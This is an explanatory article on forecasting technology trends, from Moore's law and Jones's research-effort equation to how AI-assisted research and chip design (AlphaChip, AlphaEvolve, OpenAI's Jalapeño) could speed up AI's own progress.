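# Extrapolating technology trends when AI speeds up its own development

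## What does extending a technology trend involve?

Forecasters extrapolate a technology trend by collecting past measurements of some quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the cost of a unit of electricity, fitting a simple curve to them and continuing the curve into the future. For many technologies, an exponential curve fits well. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Forecasters now extend similar curves for artificial intelligence (AI), such as the amount of computing used to train the largest models. But AI has begun to do part of the research that drives these trends, so forecasters may not be able to keep extending them in the same way.

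### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. The time it needs to double, its doubling time, then stays constant as well. If the quantity starts at x₀ and has a doubling time of T years, its value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Growth of 49% a year, for example, means a doubling about every 21 months, and a threefold rise each year means a doubling about every seven and a half months. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

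log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. For this reason people usually plot such growth on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding a fixed amount. Steady exponential growth appears there as a straight line, faster growth as a steeper one, and a forecaster needs little more than a ruler.

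Gordon Moore did nearly that in the mid-1960s, when he directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. Each point showed the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but it also means throwing away more faulty chips, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50 and reported that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975, though he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain".

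Moore also checked that such a chip was possible. At the line widths of the day, 65,000 components would cover about a quarter of a square inch, and he saw no fundamental obstacle in manufacturing faults or heat. He took the one-year doubling time from the trend line alone, and these checks gave no reason why it should be one year rather than two or five.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) confirmed that the trend had held, with complexity approximately doubling every year. That made sixteen doublings since the first planar transistor in 1959, or a factor of about 65,000. This time he also broke the increase down by cause. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had raised the density of components by a factor of about 32. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100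 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly designs that left less of the chip's surface unused.

Moore then considered how long each contribution could last. Chip area and line width still had plenty of room to improve, but he estimated that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory devices already packed their components almost as tightly as the geometry allowed. He therefore predicted that the slope would change to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures support this. Factors that multiply can be added when they are measured in doublings, and area and line width together had supplied a little over nine of the sixteen doublings, or one about every 21 months.

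### Fitted trends and causal models

Moore based his 1965 forecast on a fitted trend, an equation that relates an output only to time. He based his 1975 forecast on a very simple causal model. A causal model describes what produces the output, so a forecaster can use it to work out what happens if one of the causes changes.

A fitted trend can forecast well partly because technologies improve through many separate contributions. As long as their combined rate stays about the same, a forecaster does not need to know which of them are producing the improvement in a given year. Three quite different developments lay behind the first ten years of Moore's law, and someone who had heard of none of them could still have extended the line correctly. A causal model needs an estimate for every part, and errors in those estimates can easily reduce accuracy more than the extra detail improves it.

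Statisticians have made this precise. They generally work with a broader version of Moore's law, which *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines as an exponential fall in cost over time, so that it applies to power stations as well as to chips. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats the law as a random walk with drift and applies it to 53 technologies. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

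yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ, the drift, is the average change per period and n is a random shock. The forecaster estimates μ from past data, starts from the latest observation and adds μ once for every period ahead. Each shock stays in the series for good, so errors accumulate and the forecast becomes less certain the further it reaches. The paper gives a formula for how quickly this happens. A forecaster can thus state how large the error is likely to be while knowing nothing about why costs fall.

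All of this holds only if the drift stays the same. The equation doesn't include the causes of the trend, so a forecaster who relies on it will notice a change in those causes only after the data depart from the trend line. Moore's 1975 chart showed no slowdown, but he predicted one because he had examined the trend's causes separately.

Some forecasters base their projections on cumulative production instead of time. They use Wright's law, under which the unit cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) traces the law to Theodore Paul Wright's 1936 paper on the cost of aircraft. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used past data to compare forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time. Those based on production did only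 slightly better, and the two kinds mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Where AI progress comes from

Progress in AI has three main sources, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out in a diagram. Developers can spend more money on chips. Hardware researchers can design chips that deliver more computing for the same money. And AI researchers can find better algorithms, a term that here usually covers training methods and data preparation as well as model design.

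The first two sources show up in training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. For the most compute-intensive models, it has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Better chips account for the smaller part of this growth. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the fivefold growth by this gain leaves a factor of more than three a year from larger budgets and longer training runs, though this is only a rough estimate because the two figures cover different periods. Performance per dollar has improved even though chips have become more expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the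 performance.

Better algorithms are harder to measure because nobody can count them, so researchers measure how much computing they save. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, developers could match its accuracy at predicting text with one seven-hundredth of the training compute. Algorithmic efficiency at that level had therefore risen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

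Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, combines all three sources in one number. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 units of computing, and a year later trains its successor with 50 units and with algorithms that need only a third as much computing for the same result. Training compute has grown fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The second model's effective compute is 50 × 3 = 150 units, the amount the developer would have needed to build it with the old algorithms. Effective compute has grown 15-fold in a year, or nearly four doublings.

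A threefold yearly gain from algorithms is a reasonable central figure, but the evidence for it is imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, developers could match earlier results with half the compute after about 8.4 months, though the 95% confidence interval for this halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Another uses the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, efficiency by that measure rose 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) considers a gain of tenfold or more a year possible.

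The gain from an algorithm can also depend on the size of the model. The study of 231 models implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over ten years, against 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that for very small training runs the algorithmic gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. Most of the progress it measured at the larger scale of 2023 came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That change helps far more in large training runs than in small ones, so some of what counts as algorithmic progress may have depended on the growth of computing. The example above multiplies the two as if they were separate, which is convenient but not quite right.

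### When the output becomes an input

People did the research for most of the period these trends cover, but they now share it with AI. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 reports that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic. The share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is more informative because writing code is only one part of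 research. The paper also notes that AI helps design chips, but it gives no comparable figure.

These contributions create feedback loops, in which a system's output returns to it as an input. In the software loop, AI helps find better algorithms, which developers use to train better AI. In the chip design loop, AI helps engineers design better chips, which provide the computing power for more capable AI. In the money loop, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. The loops run at different speeds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) identifies the main delay in the software loop as the time it takes to train a leading model, about three months, whereas a new chip technology takes many months to reach users in large numbers.

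Economists call an input exogenous when something outside the system being forecast sets its growth, as when a government fixes a research budget for its own reasons, and endogenous when its growth depends on the system's own output. The most important input here is research effort, the combined quantity of people, computing and other resources used to find improvements. Research effort behind Moore's law rose steeply over the decades, and a forecaster could treat that rise as exogenous. As AI takes over research work, the amount of research done increasingly depends on AI's own progress.

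How much difference this makes depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more research effort yields 0.5% more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5, and if it stays at 0.5, doubling the effort raises the flow of improvements by only about 41%. Each link in a feedback loop has its own elasticity, so a gain can shrink as it passes through the loop. When the loop is strong enough, growth becomes superexponential, which means the percentage growth rate rises over time. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the line on the logarithmic scale bends upward.

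A trend can continue, speed up or slow down when AI contributes to its own development. If AI's contribution only makes up for a slowdown in the hiring of researchers, the trend line stays straight and the old forecast is right, but for a new reason. AI could also bend the line upward, for a while or for a long time. Or the line could flatten despite the feedback loop, because good ideas become harder to find or chips run short. A forecaster cannot tell which of these to expect from a straight run of past data alone, just as forecasters could not tell from Moore's chart in 1975.

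## What do such trends assume about research effort?

Moore plotted components per chip against time but did not plot the number of people working on chips. If that number was rising, it contributed to the slope of his line. A forecaster who extends the line therefore assumes, usually without noticing, that research effort will keep rising as it did before. Economists have measured how much research effort rose over the course of Moore's law.

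### The effort behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of chip density with the research that went into it. They added up the research spending of semiconductor companies and chip-equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers. The result is the "effective number of researchers", meaning the number the industry could have hired at that wage with its whole research budget. This measures research effort better than a headcount because it also reflects spending on laboratories and machines, but it depends on which firms one counts and how one treats companies that also make other products.

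Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose about 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling roughly every two years. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) gives the density growth as a constant 35% a year. That rate is continuously compounded (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by two years) and equals 41% growth from one year to the next.

Transistor density grew at a steady percentage rate from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to sustain that rate grew 18-fold. If each researcher in 2014 had contributed as large a percentage improvement as a researcher in 1971, density would have been doubling about every 40 days by then. A chart of density alone doesn't show this, because the rise in effort almost exactly offset the fall in what each researcher achieved.

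### Jones's law of motion

Growth economists already had an equation for this situation. Several influential models of the early 1990s implied that the number of researchers sets the growth rate of technology, so that a rising number of researchers should make growth faster and faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this and proposed a modified model. Cunningham and colleagues apply its central equation to AI in the form

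dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as chip density or algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the amount by which it improves per unit of time. L is research effort. (A constant that depends only on the units of measurement is left out.)

The exponent λ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to effort at a given moment. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many improvements. λ may well be lower, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's results.

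The exponent β describes how progress so far affects further progress. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes φ for 1−β and describes two opposing effects, whose net result the exponent captures. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, which he calls "standing on shoulders". But researchers may also find the easiest ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find. When β = 0, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement, as the older models assumed. When β is between 0 and 1, the same effort yields larger absolute improvements as technology advances, but smaller percentage improvements. When β is above 1, even the absolute improvements shrink.

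Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = (dA/dt)/A = L^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If effort grows at the rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = (λ/β) · n

This is the steady state. As long as β is positive, the system moves towards it by itself. If technology grows more slowly than the steady-state rate, the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom, so growth speeds up. If technology grows faster than that rate, the reverse happens and growth slows down.

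In this model, a straight line on a logarithmic scale requires research effort that grows exponentially. A large but constant number of researchers isn't enough. In Jones's exposition, research effort is set outside the model and grows with the population.

Moore's law fits the equation well. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, a continuous growth rate of about 6.7% a year, so λ/β must be about 35/6.7, or a little over 5. With λ = 1, β is about 0.2, which matches the value Bloom and colleagues report. The industry doubled its research effort a little more than four times, while density doubled about 21 times. The returns to research, measured as doublings of technology per doubling of effort, were therefore about five.

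Chip improvements have become "harder to find" in percentage terms, but not in absolute terms. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the phrase because a chip is some 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. The comment argues that it would be odd to expect the same number of people to achieve this, and that exponential growth should not be the automatic baseline. The objection is right that the absolute improvement per researcher rises, and with β = 0.2 it does so in proportion to A^0.8. But a forecaster who extends an exponential trend has already chosen percentage growth as the baseline, and by that measure each researcher achieved about one-eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

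### What happens when effort stops growing

Suppose that an industry in this steady state freezes its research effort. Nobody is dismissed and the budget stays at its record level, but it no longer rises. With L fixed, the growth rate falls as technology advances, according to dg/dt = −βg². The solution is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β·g₀·t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. With g₀ = 35% a year and β = 0.2, the growth rate after ten years is 0.35/1.7, or about 21% a year. The table follows the same calculation over two decades.

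| Years since effort stopped growing | Growth rate of density (continuous) | Doubling time at that rate | Density if effort is frozen | Density if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 31% | 2.3 years | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 21% | 3.4 years | 14 | 33 |
| 20 | 15% | 4.8 years | 80 | about 1,100 |

In this calculation, progress continues but falls further behind the trend each year. The first two years matter most to a forecaster because, even at the end of them, density is only about 4% below the trend, a gap that ordinary variation between products could easily hide. By the time the slowdown is obvious, a ten-year forecast based on the trend has overestimated density by a factor of more than two.

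The result depends on β itself, but past data on a steady trend determine only the ratio λ/β. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, so that λ = 0.5, the same history implies β = 0.1, and growth would fall to about 26% after ten years instead of 21%. Both pairs of values fit the past equally well and give the same forecast if effort keeps rising at its old rate. They give different forecasts of how quickly growth changes once effort departs from that rate, and data from a period of smooth growth cannot show which is right.

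### The same reading for AI

Research effort in AI has grown far faster than effort in chips ever did. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts the yearly factor at 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for Google DeepMind. These figures cover all employees, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

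AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how fast experimental computing has grown, but the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

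To combine people and computing into one measure of effort, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year with a weight of one-third, and experimental computing grew 3.3-fold with a weight of two-thirds, research effort would have grown about threefold a year. At that pace, it would rise 18-fold in a little over two and a half years, an increase that took the chip industry more than four decades.

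Algorithmic efficiency rose about threefold a year, on the central estimate, while developers were also tripling the resources they put into improving it. On these rough figures, each doubling of effort came with about one doubling of efficiency, though published estimates of the returns to AI research vary a good deal. The threefold rate therefore depends on how fast developers increase their effort.

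If research effort has grown at a constant exponential rate, past data alone can't show whether efficiency depends on time or on effort, because an equation using either one will fit equally well. The two equations' forecasts will differ only once that growth rate changes.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this reasoning to a widely used trend. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the AI has a 50% chance of completing it. For software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The paper models the time horizon as the product of training compute and algorithms, and assumes that better algorithms come from computing used for experiments. Since the time horizon and computing both grew at steady rates, the paper's model implies that their growth rates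 are proportional. If computing grew at half its previous rate, the time horizon would too, and would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

This result assumes that experimental computing is the only research input, so AI cannot speed up its own improvement by doing the work of researchers. This is a strong assumption, and the paper calls it contestable. The paper forecasts the effect of slower growth in computing if such feedback stays negligible, and it would overstate the slowdown if AI labour could make up for the shortfall in chips.

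If research effort were frozen, AI progress would probably also slow much sooner than growth in chip density. In the frozen-effort equation, the growth rate halves after 1/(β·g₀) years, which is about 14 years for Moore's law. For AI, if λ and β are both 1, a threefold yearly rise in effort sustains a threefold yearly rise in efficiency. The continuous growth rate at the start of the freeze is then 110% a year, and it halves in about 11 months. Two years after the freeze, efficiency would have risen about 3.2-fold instead of ninefold. If λ and β were both 0.5, the halving would take nearly two years, and delays between research and results would lengthen it further. Even so, a change in effort would make a forecast wrong much sooner for AI than for chips.

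### Why trend forecasts worked, and what would change that

Ignoring research effort did little harm to chip forecasts, because the industry increased its effort at a fairly even rate for more than four decades. Anyone who extended Moore's law in 1980 implicitly assumed that companies would go on spending more, and they did. Chip density also responded slowly to effort, so a few years of low spending would hardly have shown in the trend.

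Research effort is also hard to measure. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers, and no series for total research spending over time. Even with such a series, a forecaster would need a price index to convert dollars into effort, and no standard index suits research, where computing gets rapidly cheaper while wages do not. Extending past efficiency gains in a straight line avoids these problems, provided that effort keeps growing as before.

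That condition can fail if research effort starts growing more slowly. Research effort can outgrow the population only while research takes a rising share of workers or spending, and that share has an upper limit. In work listed in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones and John Fernald estimate that two such temporary sources of growth, rising education and rising research intensity, may account for up to 75% of US economic growth over the 50 years before 2014. They expect growth to slow substantially at some point once those sources run out, though they say AI could offset this by replacing some workers.

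AI companies are much further from a growth rate they could sustain indefinitely. A company with 5,000 employees that doubled its staff every year would employ more than five million after ten years. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* identifies no hard limit on hiring before 2033 but describes serious financial limits by then as plausible. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* makes a similar case about revenue, which helps pay for the research. An industry that now triples or quadruples every year will probably slow to a doubling, then to 50% growth and eventually to 20–30%, as its companies approach the size of the world's largest firms.

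Recent data on computing growth are mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the computing power of the total stock of chips must eventually slow to the same rate. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was still rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Individual companies can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't rise indefinitely.

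Effort could also start to grow faster, and a forecast based on the past trend would then be too low. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, an average of less than 7% a year. They estimate that if AI could do all the work of AI research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce by the same factor within months or years. In Jones's equation, research effort (L) would then depend on the level of technology (A), so a forecaster could no longer assume a growth rate for effort and calculate the growth of technology from it.

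## Was feedback already part of Moore's law?

Engineers have used computers to design chips for about half a century. Those chips went into faster computers, which engineers then used to design the next chips. This feedback loop was running for most of the period in which chip density doubled every two years, yet the doubling time stayed constant.

### How computers came to design computers

In the late 1960s, chip design was largely manual. Engineers tested a circuit by wiring up separate components on a board and measuring the voltages. Draughtsmen laid it out by drawing every transistor and wire on large sheets and cutting each layer of the pattern into red plastic film with a knife. A camera then shrank the pattern to the size of the chip. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, still few enough to draw by hand.

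Software from a field called electronic design automation took over these steps one by one. Circuit simulation replaced the test board. SPICE, a program that the University of California, Berkeley, released in 1973, calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit at one instant, moves forward by a tiny time step and calculates again. Engineers could find many faults before they manufactured anything.

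Automatic placement and routing replaced the draughtsmen. A placement program positions each piece of the circuit, mainly to keep the wires short, and a routing program finds paths for the wires so that they don't touch. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all, so simulated annealing, a common method from the 1980s, makes random swaps. It keeps every swap that improves the layout and, early on, some that make it worse, because accepting only improvements can leave the layout stuck far from the best one.

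Logic synthesis software, which became a commercial product in the late 1980s, replaced drawing individual logic gates. A designer describes what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock, in a language such as Verilog, and the software selects the gates that will do it.

Chip factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. Many features are smaller than the light's wavelength, so corners and narrow lines blur. Masks used to have the shapes the designer had drawn. In computational lithography, software calculates a distorted mask whose blurred image matches the design, which takes a great deal of computing for a whole chip.

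Modern chips have far too many transistors for anyone to design by hand. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has 208 billion. A person who drew one every second without a break would need about 6,600 years, not counting the time to check the drawing.

### The design productivity gap

Even with these tools, designers had trouble keeping up. Chip companies used to publish joint plans called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). ITRS's *Design* (2001) describes a "design productivity gap", in which the number of transistors that fit on a chip grows faster than designers' ability to use them well. It calls the cost of design the greatest threat to the roadmap, ahead of any manufacturing problem.

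In the roadmap's chapter on chip types, ITRS considered productivity growth of 42% per manufacturing generation insufficient and 100% enough to preserve designers' freedom. If the transistor count doubles each generation while output per designer rises by 42%, the work needed to fill a chip with new circuits grows by a factor of 2/1.42, or about 41%. After five generations, a company would need more than five times as many designers per chip, or it would have to fill the extra space with memory and copies of existing circuits, which take little new design.

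The roadmap also estimated what designing a typical chip for a portable device would have cost if design methods had not changed since 1993. The second row of the table comes from ITRS's *Design* (2011).

| Edition | Design cost with new methods | Design cost without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 23 |
| 2011 | $25.7 million | $7,708 million | 300 |

A company facing a $7.7 billion bill to design a chip for a portable device would have built a simpler chip instead. The money saved is therefore hypothetical, and the last column measures how much more the new methods let designers attempt. Faster computers produced only part of the gain. The 2001 edition also includes gains from reusing finished circuit blocks and from changes in how engineers divided their work.

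The ratio grew at a fairly steady pace. A 300-fold increase over the 18 years from 1993 to 2011 is a doubling about every 2.2 years, close to the pace of chip density itself. By these estimates, better methods raised designers' output roughly in step with the chips they had to design. But part of the gap moved to software closely tied to the hardware. The 2011 edition estimated that productivity in writing this software doubled every five years, while the capability of the chips doubled every three.

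### The loop is inside the slope

A small change to Jones's equation for the growth of technology brings the loop in. Suppose that research effort is

L = H · A^k

where H is the effort people supply and k measures how strongly better technology (A) raises their output. If k were 0.3, chips twice as good would make the same engineers about 23% more productive. With this L, the growth rate of technology becomes

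g = L^λ / A^β = H^λ / A^(β − λk)

The equation has the same form as before, with β − λk in place of β. As long as this exponent is positive, human effort that grows at a steady rate n still leads to steady exponential growth. The feedback raises the growth rate from λn/β to λn/(β − λk).

The slope of a line fitted to chip density therefore already includes the feedback. The β of about 0.2 for chips is probably also close to the combined exponent, because an engineer who got twice as much done with a faster computer still counted as one engineer in the data behind it. With λ = 1, a β of 0.2 without feedback gives the same history and forecast as a β of 0.5 with k = 0.3.

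So a change in k would be a reason to abandon Moore's law, but the mere discovery that computers help to design computers is not. If k rose from 0.3 to 0.4 in this example, the exponent would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the long-run growth rate of density would double, from 35% to about 70% a year. Growth would speed up slowly, reaching only about 47% a year after ten years if human effort kept growing at about 7% a year and nothing else changed. At k = 0.5 the exponent would be zero, and growth would no longer settle at any steady rate.

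Feedback at its usual strength did not keep physical limits from slowing the trend either. According to *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, density stopped doubling with each manufacturing generation from 2008, partly because the finer patterns were hard to print, which restricted how designers could arrange circuits. Better design software could work around some of these restrictions but not remove them.

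### Could AI replace the designers?

The argument assumes that AI is just another design tool, but it may be more than that. Chan and colleagues accept that better chips have long powered better design tools. But in their discussion of AI software research, they argue that AI may be different because it replaces people on a growing share of the tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the work than the last. In the equation above, k would keep rising. If AI did all of the work, the growth of H would hardly matter.

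But older design software also replaced people. Nobody routes a processor's wires by hand any more, and software now does almost all of what chip design involved in 1970. People were still needed because larger chips created new work. ITRS reported that by 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many engineers checking designs as making them. The industry's research effort kept rising even as software took over more tasks.

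To break this pattern, AI would have to do both the old tasks and the new ones. There is some reason to expect that it will, because a language model can read a specification, write Verilog, run the simulator and revise its own work, while a routing program can only route. It can be hard to tell from the evidence whether AI has begun to strengthen the feedback, as the best-known early case shows.

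### AlphaChip and its baselines

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature* in 2021 by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, described a system that places large circuit blocks on a chip one at a time. After each layout, the system, later named AlphaChip, receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding, and training adjusts its neural network towards choices that score well. It first practises on other chip designs so that it needs less training on a new one. The paper reported that within six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months. Google used the method for its own AI chips, called TPUs.

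Other researchers doubted the comparison. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's published code together with a reconstruction of the parts Google had not released. Simulated annealing and a commercial placement program often did better. In a separate critique, Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at the design software company Synopsys, argued that the original paper had used weak baselines and left out details needed to reproduce it.

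Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 test had skipped the practice on other designs, used one-twentieth as many processes to gather training experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped training too early. The test circuits also came from older manufacturing generations. *Nature* investigated the criticism and kept the original paper, with an addendum. Google has since reported that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of one TPU and 25 of a later one, and that its layouts used about 3% less wire than the human ones in the first and about 6% less in the second.

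The reply weakens the 2023 test, since testing a learning method without its usual training doesn't fairly measure the original. But Google's comparison with its own engineers doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best conventional software given the same computing power. If simulated annealing would have done as well, AlphaChip replaced one automatic method with another, and the feedback is about as strong as it was before. The later TPUs are better evidence of a change in the feedback, because AlphaChip laid out more of each successive chip.

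### AlphaEvolve

AlphaChip does one job, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general system that uses the company's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the models to mutation in biological evolution. The method needs only a program and a way to score it, so it works on circuits as well as software.

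AlphaEvolve simplified the Verilog code of a circuit that multiplies matrices, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google built the change into an upcoming TPU. In software, the same article reports that a better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made an important part of Gemini run 23% faster, and that better scheduling recovered 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup in a routine that handles a model's attention to earlier text.

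Gemini thus helped to shorten the training of its successors, which is a complete feedback loop. But the 23% gain applied to only one part of the work and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. At the central estimate of threefold growth a year, algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% about every three days, so the training gain alone would be invisible in the trend. Many such gains together could matter a great deal, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes optimised algorithms in use across critical parts of the company's infrastructure.

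### Chips that AI helped design in 2026

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is designed to run trained language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory, in nine months. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time at 18 months to two years, and Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, also reports that OpenAI halved the typical schedule.

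Besides AI, OpenAI credited the short schedule to close work between its hardware and software teams and to the experience of its partner Broadcom. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out and also credits money and the quality of the team. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months AI saved.

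The effect on individual circuits is clearer. *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, lists the figures for changes that OpenAI's models proposed and that OpenAI described in November. The standard circuit cells took up about 13% less area in the vector unit and about 10% less in the matrix unit. One multiplier became about 15% smaller and needed one clock cycle instead of two. In work with the chip maker AMD, OpenAI's models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% on graphics processor designs that engineers had already carefully optimised. AMD has included some of these changes in a design it has sent to the factory.

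More specialised tools have produced gains of similar size. Samsung used DSO.ai, a Synopsys optimiser that learns by trial and error, on its 2-nanometre process and got 12% more performance, 25% lower power use and 5% less area.

Results for a whole chip are larger but are weaker evidence of AI's contribution. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that in tests, the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as the systems it was compared with. Much of that advantage comes from an architecture that was built for language models and moves less data. The announcement also compares AI with people more directly. For selected parts of one model, programs that AI wrote for the chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

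### A better chip or faster improvement

A one-time gain in chip quality is different from a faster rate of improvement. Suppose that AI adds 14% to the performance per dollar of one generation of AI chips, on top of the usual 49% a year, and gives later generations no further boost. The trend line shifts up by 14%, or about four months of ordinary progress, which is a structural break in its level. Its slope stays the same, so chips ten years later are still 14% better than the old forecast.

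If chips came out every year and AI made each generation an extra 14% better than it would otherwise have been, growth would rise from 49% to about 70% a year. After ten years, chips would be 3.7 times as good as under the old forecast. The first generation looks the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't determine which one applies from the gains on Jalapeño and AMD's designs.

OpenAI described the AMD result as roughly a year's worth of progress in less than five months, which would make work on those circuits at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more modest comparison for Jalapeño. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that he thought human designers could have found the same improvements about a month later.

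Either speed-up could run into diminishing returns. Circuits that AI has already shrunk by 13% have less room for improvement, much as Moore in 1975 expected circuit cleverness to run out. But every new chip brings new circuits to optimise, and the models are improving too. OpenAI asked several of its models to speed up two small, publicly available processor designs. With about the same computing budget, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on one of them. Designs that failed the tests counted as zero in the average, so part of the improvement may come from fewer failures instead of faster circuits. Even so, this kind of evidence would point to a rising k, because the AI designer improved within a single series of models, much faster than design software used to.

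Shorter design times could also raise the growth rate, but only if each generation still brings as much improvement as before. If companies release chips twice as often and each one improves half as much, the growth rate stays the same. Much of the improvement between generations comes from new manufacturing processes and the factories that run them, which take years to build. Faster design does little to shorten that time.

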